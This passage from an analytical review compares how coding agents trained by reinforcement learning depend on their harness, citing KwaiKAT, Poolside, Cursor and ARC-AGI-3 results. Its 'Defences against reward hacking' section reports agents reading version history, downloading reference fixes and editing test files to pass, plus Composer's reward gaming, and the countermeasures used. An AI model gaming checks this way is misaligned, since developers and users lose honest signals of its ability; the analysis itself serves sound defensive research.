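The team trained the model by reinforcement learning in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that leaves the history intact, and in more complex harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. It also rewrote tool names, arguments and prompts in the training data, and added faults such as missing dependencies and cut-off outputs.

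The report doesn't ablate any of this or compare the model with one trained in a single harness. Its main tests use Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so they don't measure transfer to a new harness.

The team did measure faults in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where the agent's code runs. In an audit of early rollouts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Repairs brought the rate of wrong feedback below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Its diagnosis of harness overfitting is plausible, but without measurements it could be wrong, as the earlier diagnosis was.

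An outside test provides some evidence. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, compared KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model it was built from, on SWE-bench Verified:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 67.4 | 67.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Code | 63.4 | 66.8 | +3.4 |
| OpenCode | 60.6 | 64.8 | +4.2 |

Du and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that a gain in one harness may not carry over to another, though they say they can't isolate the cause. The third row doesn't fit simple overfitting to the training harnesses. The KwaiKAT team names OpenHands among its training harnesses but not OpenCode, yet the model gained nothing in OpenHands and the most in OpenCode. The original model was already strongest in OpenHands, so it may have had less room to improve there. With 500 tasks, each difference also has a standard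 error of up to 3 points, so the true gains could be about equal.

### Laguna and training in the shipped harness

Poolside combines the two approaches. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026), the company trains its two Laguna models by reinforcement learning in the harness it ships to customers, with the same tools and prompt format.

Poolside introduced a variety of harnesses earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, by adding 1.3 billion tokens of work done in OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. These made up about 3% of the roughly 40 billion tokens in each pass through the data. Poolside kept each harness's way of summarising history, starting sub-agents and reminding the model of its task.

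Poolside says this variety improved generalisation in internal evaluations, but gives no numbers. All its published agent scores come from its own harness, pool. We therefore can't tell whether the 3% made the models more adaptable, or whether later reinforcement learning in a single harness undid some of the benefit. Le and colleagues' controlled experiment with four harnesses doesn't answer these questions either, because its training gains were too small.

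### Connecting a production harness to training

According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor runs a separate copy of its production backend so that it can train in its production harness. It needs the copy because some of the harness's tools, such as semantic code search, depend on Cursor's servers.

It also deliberately makes the training harness differ from production in places. Some tools check their arguments more strictly in training, which encourages more precise calls. This is the reverse of a harness that silently repairs bad calls, because the model loses reward for mistakes that the production tool might tolerate.

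Composer 2 also summarises its own work when a long session fills the context, then continues from the summary. Harnesses often do this job for the model. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries that preserve what it needs later. Cursor says this consistently produced fewer errors than summarising with a separate prompt and used far fewer tokens, but the report doesn't give figures for the comparison.

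A harness that rewrites the history can also leave training without the exact tokens the model chose, which the policy gradient needs. Converting a saved transcript back into tokens can produce different ones. The KwaiKAT team found such differences in about 40% of samples on tasks of around 200 turns, and solved the problem by bypassing the usual chat interface.

Du and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong instead place a recorder between the harness and the model. The recorder saves each token and its probability as the model produces them, so the team can train through Claude Code, OpenHands or OpenCode without modifying the harness. They leave out any text they can't reliably match to the recorded tokens. During training, the recomputed log probabilities had a median correlation of at least 0.998 with the recorded ones in all three harnesses.

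Small differences in format can also appear after training. Poolside says that a missing newline or an extra space can significantly degrade a deployed model, so it checks after every step that the production format reproduces the training text exactly. Poolside doesn't measure the damage, but its claim is consistent with the readout drift that Mu and colleagues measured on small web tasks.

Du and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in each harness and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The scores after training are the best from repeated tests during a single run per harness, so they are probably somewhat too high. The last of 26 tests in OpenHands gave a score of 68.6%.

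Some of the changes look useful in any harness. In OpenHands, the share of attempts in which the model reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% to 0.15% of calls. Other changes look specific to the harness. When inspecting files in OpenHands, the model came to use the file viewer more and shell commands less, whereas in Claude Code it came to use the dedicated file tools less. Du and colleagues didn't test the trained copies in each other's harnesses, so how much of each gain would transfer is unknown.

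### Defences against reward hacking

Du and colleagues also provide some of the few published counts of shortcuts in this kind of training. They measured these rates before adding the defences:

| Problem | Rate | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Block network access with a firewall that the agent can't change |
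| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo edits to them before grading |
| The grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

The first three rates probably include some innocent behaviour, since programmers often read a project's history and update its tests. In the last case the agent does nothing wrong, but it can earn a reward for a fix it didn't write.

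Other developers found the same weakness in version histories. The KwaiKAT team removes these histories from its training environments. Poolside found that agents could cheat on all four of its public agent benchmarks by using leaked histories or searching the web for the solution. It removed the leaked histories before testing Laguna, then checked the test runs with an automated judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

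Poolside's training rewards also close the loophole that Composer found. A solved task gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0. Making a malformed tool call or stopping before a minimum number of calls gets −0.1, so trying and failing scores better than either. The tokens of any step that causes a tool error also get a 0.05 penalty, so the penalty applies to the step where the mistake occurred. Poolside doesn't report how often these problems occurred without the penalties.

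Cursor adds penalties as the model develops new habits. During Composer 2's training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only its terminal tool. Cursor also penalises the model for creating to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. Cursor's report doesn't give frequencies for these behaviours or describe how well each penalty worked.

Discarding failed attempts can still be reasonable when the infrastructure caused the failure. Du and colleagues exclude attempts that time out or fail during setup, which removed 7.1% of attempts in Claude Code, 6.4% in OpenCode and 2.4% in OpenHands. In principle, a model could avoid a bad score by letting an attempt time out, much as Composer did with broken calls. Their method compares attempts at the same task, which should remove most of that incentive, and they don't report seeing the behaviour. Poolside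 avoids the problem by giving timeouts a reward of 0, the same as any other failure.

### When a score depends on the setup

Even a large gain in the developer's harness may be hard to interpret. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model, by training it further on code and then by reinforcement learning. The report gives these scores on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | In Cursor's harness | Reported by Kimi's developers |
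|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2 | 73.7 | – |

Composer 2 gained 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but scored only 0.7 points above the figure Kimi's developers report for the original model. Much of the gain may therefore come from adapting to Cursor's harness. Composer 2's score in the setup Kimi's developers used would help check this, but the report doesn't include it.

Terminal-Bench provides stronger evidence of a broader improvement. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on it, while Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% in Cursor's harness and 50.8% in its developers' tests, so the choice of baseline matters much less. The largest gain, from 36.0% to 61.3%, is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and ran only in its own harness.

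OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scores almost 30 percentage points apart under two setups on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. In November 2026 the model scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

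ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, explains the two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had an even larger gap:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
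| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort helped greatly in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapted one. At maximum effort, the adapted run also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098. The gap between harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra is about 30 points, but this doesn't show that the newer model depends less on the adapted harness, because its score in that harness can't exceed 100%.

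These results show that the models' performance depends on the setup, but not that training caused the dependence. Almost any model might do better with access to its earlier reasoning, however it was trained, because it wouldn't have to work out the same rules again. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained its models with their reasoning preserved, which would make relying on notes unfamiliar to them. Either explanation could account for the gap, so OpenAI or ARC Prize would have to test a version of the model from before reinforcement learning in both setups to tell them apart.
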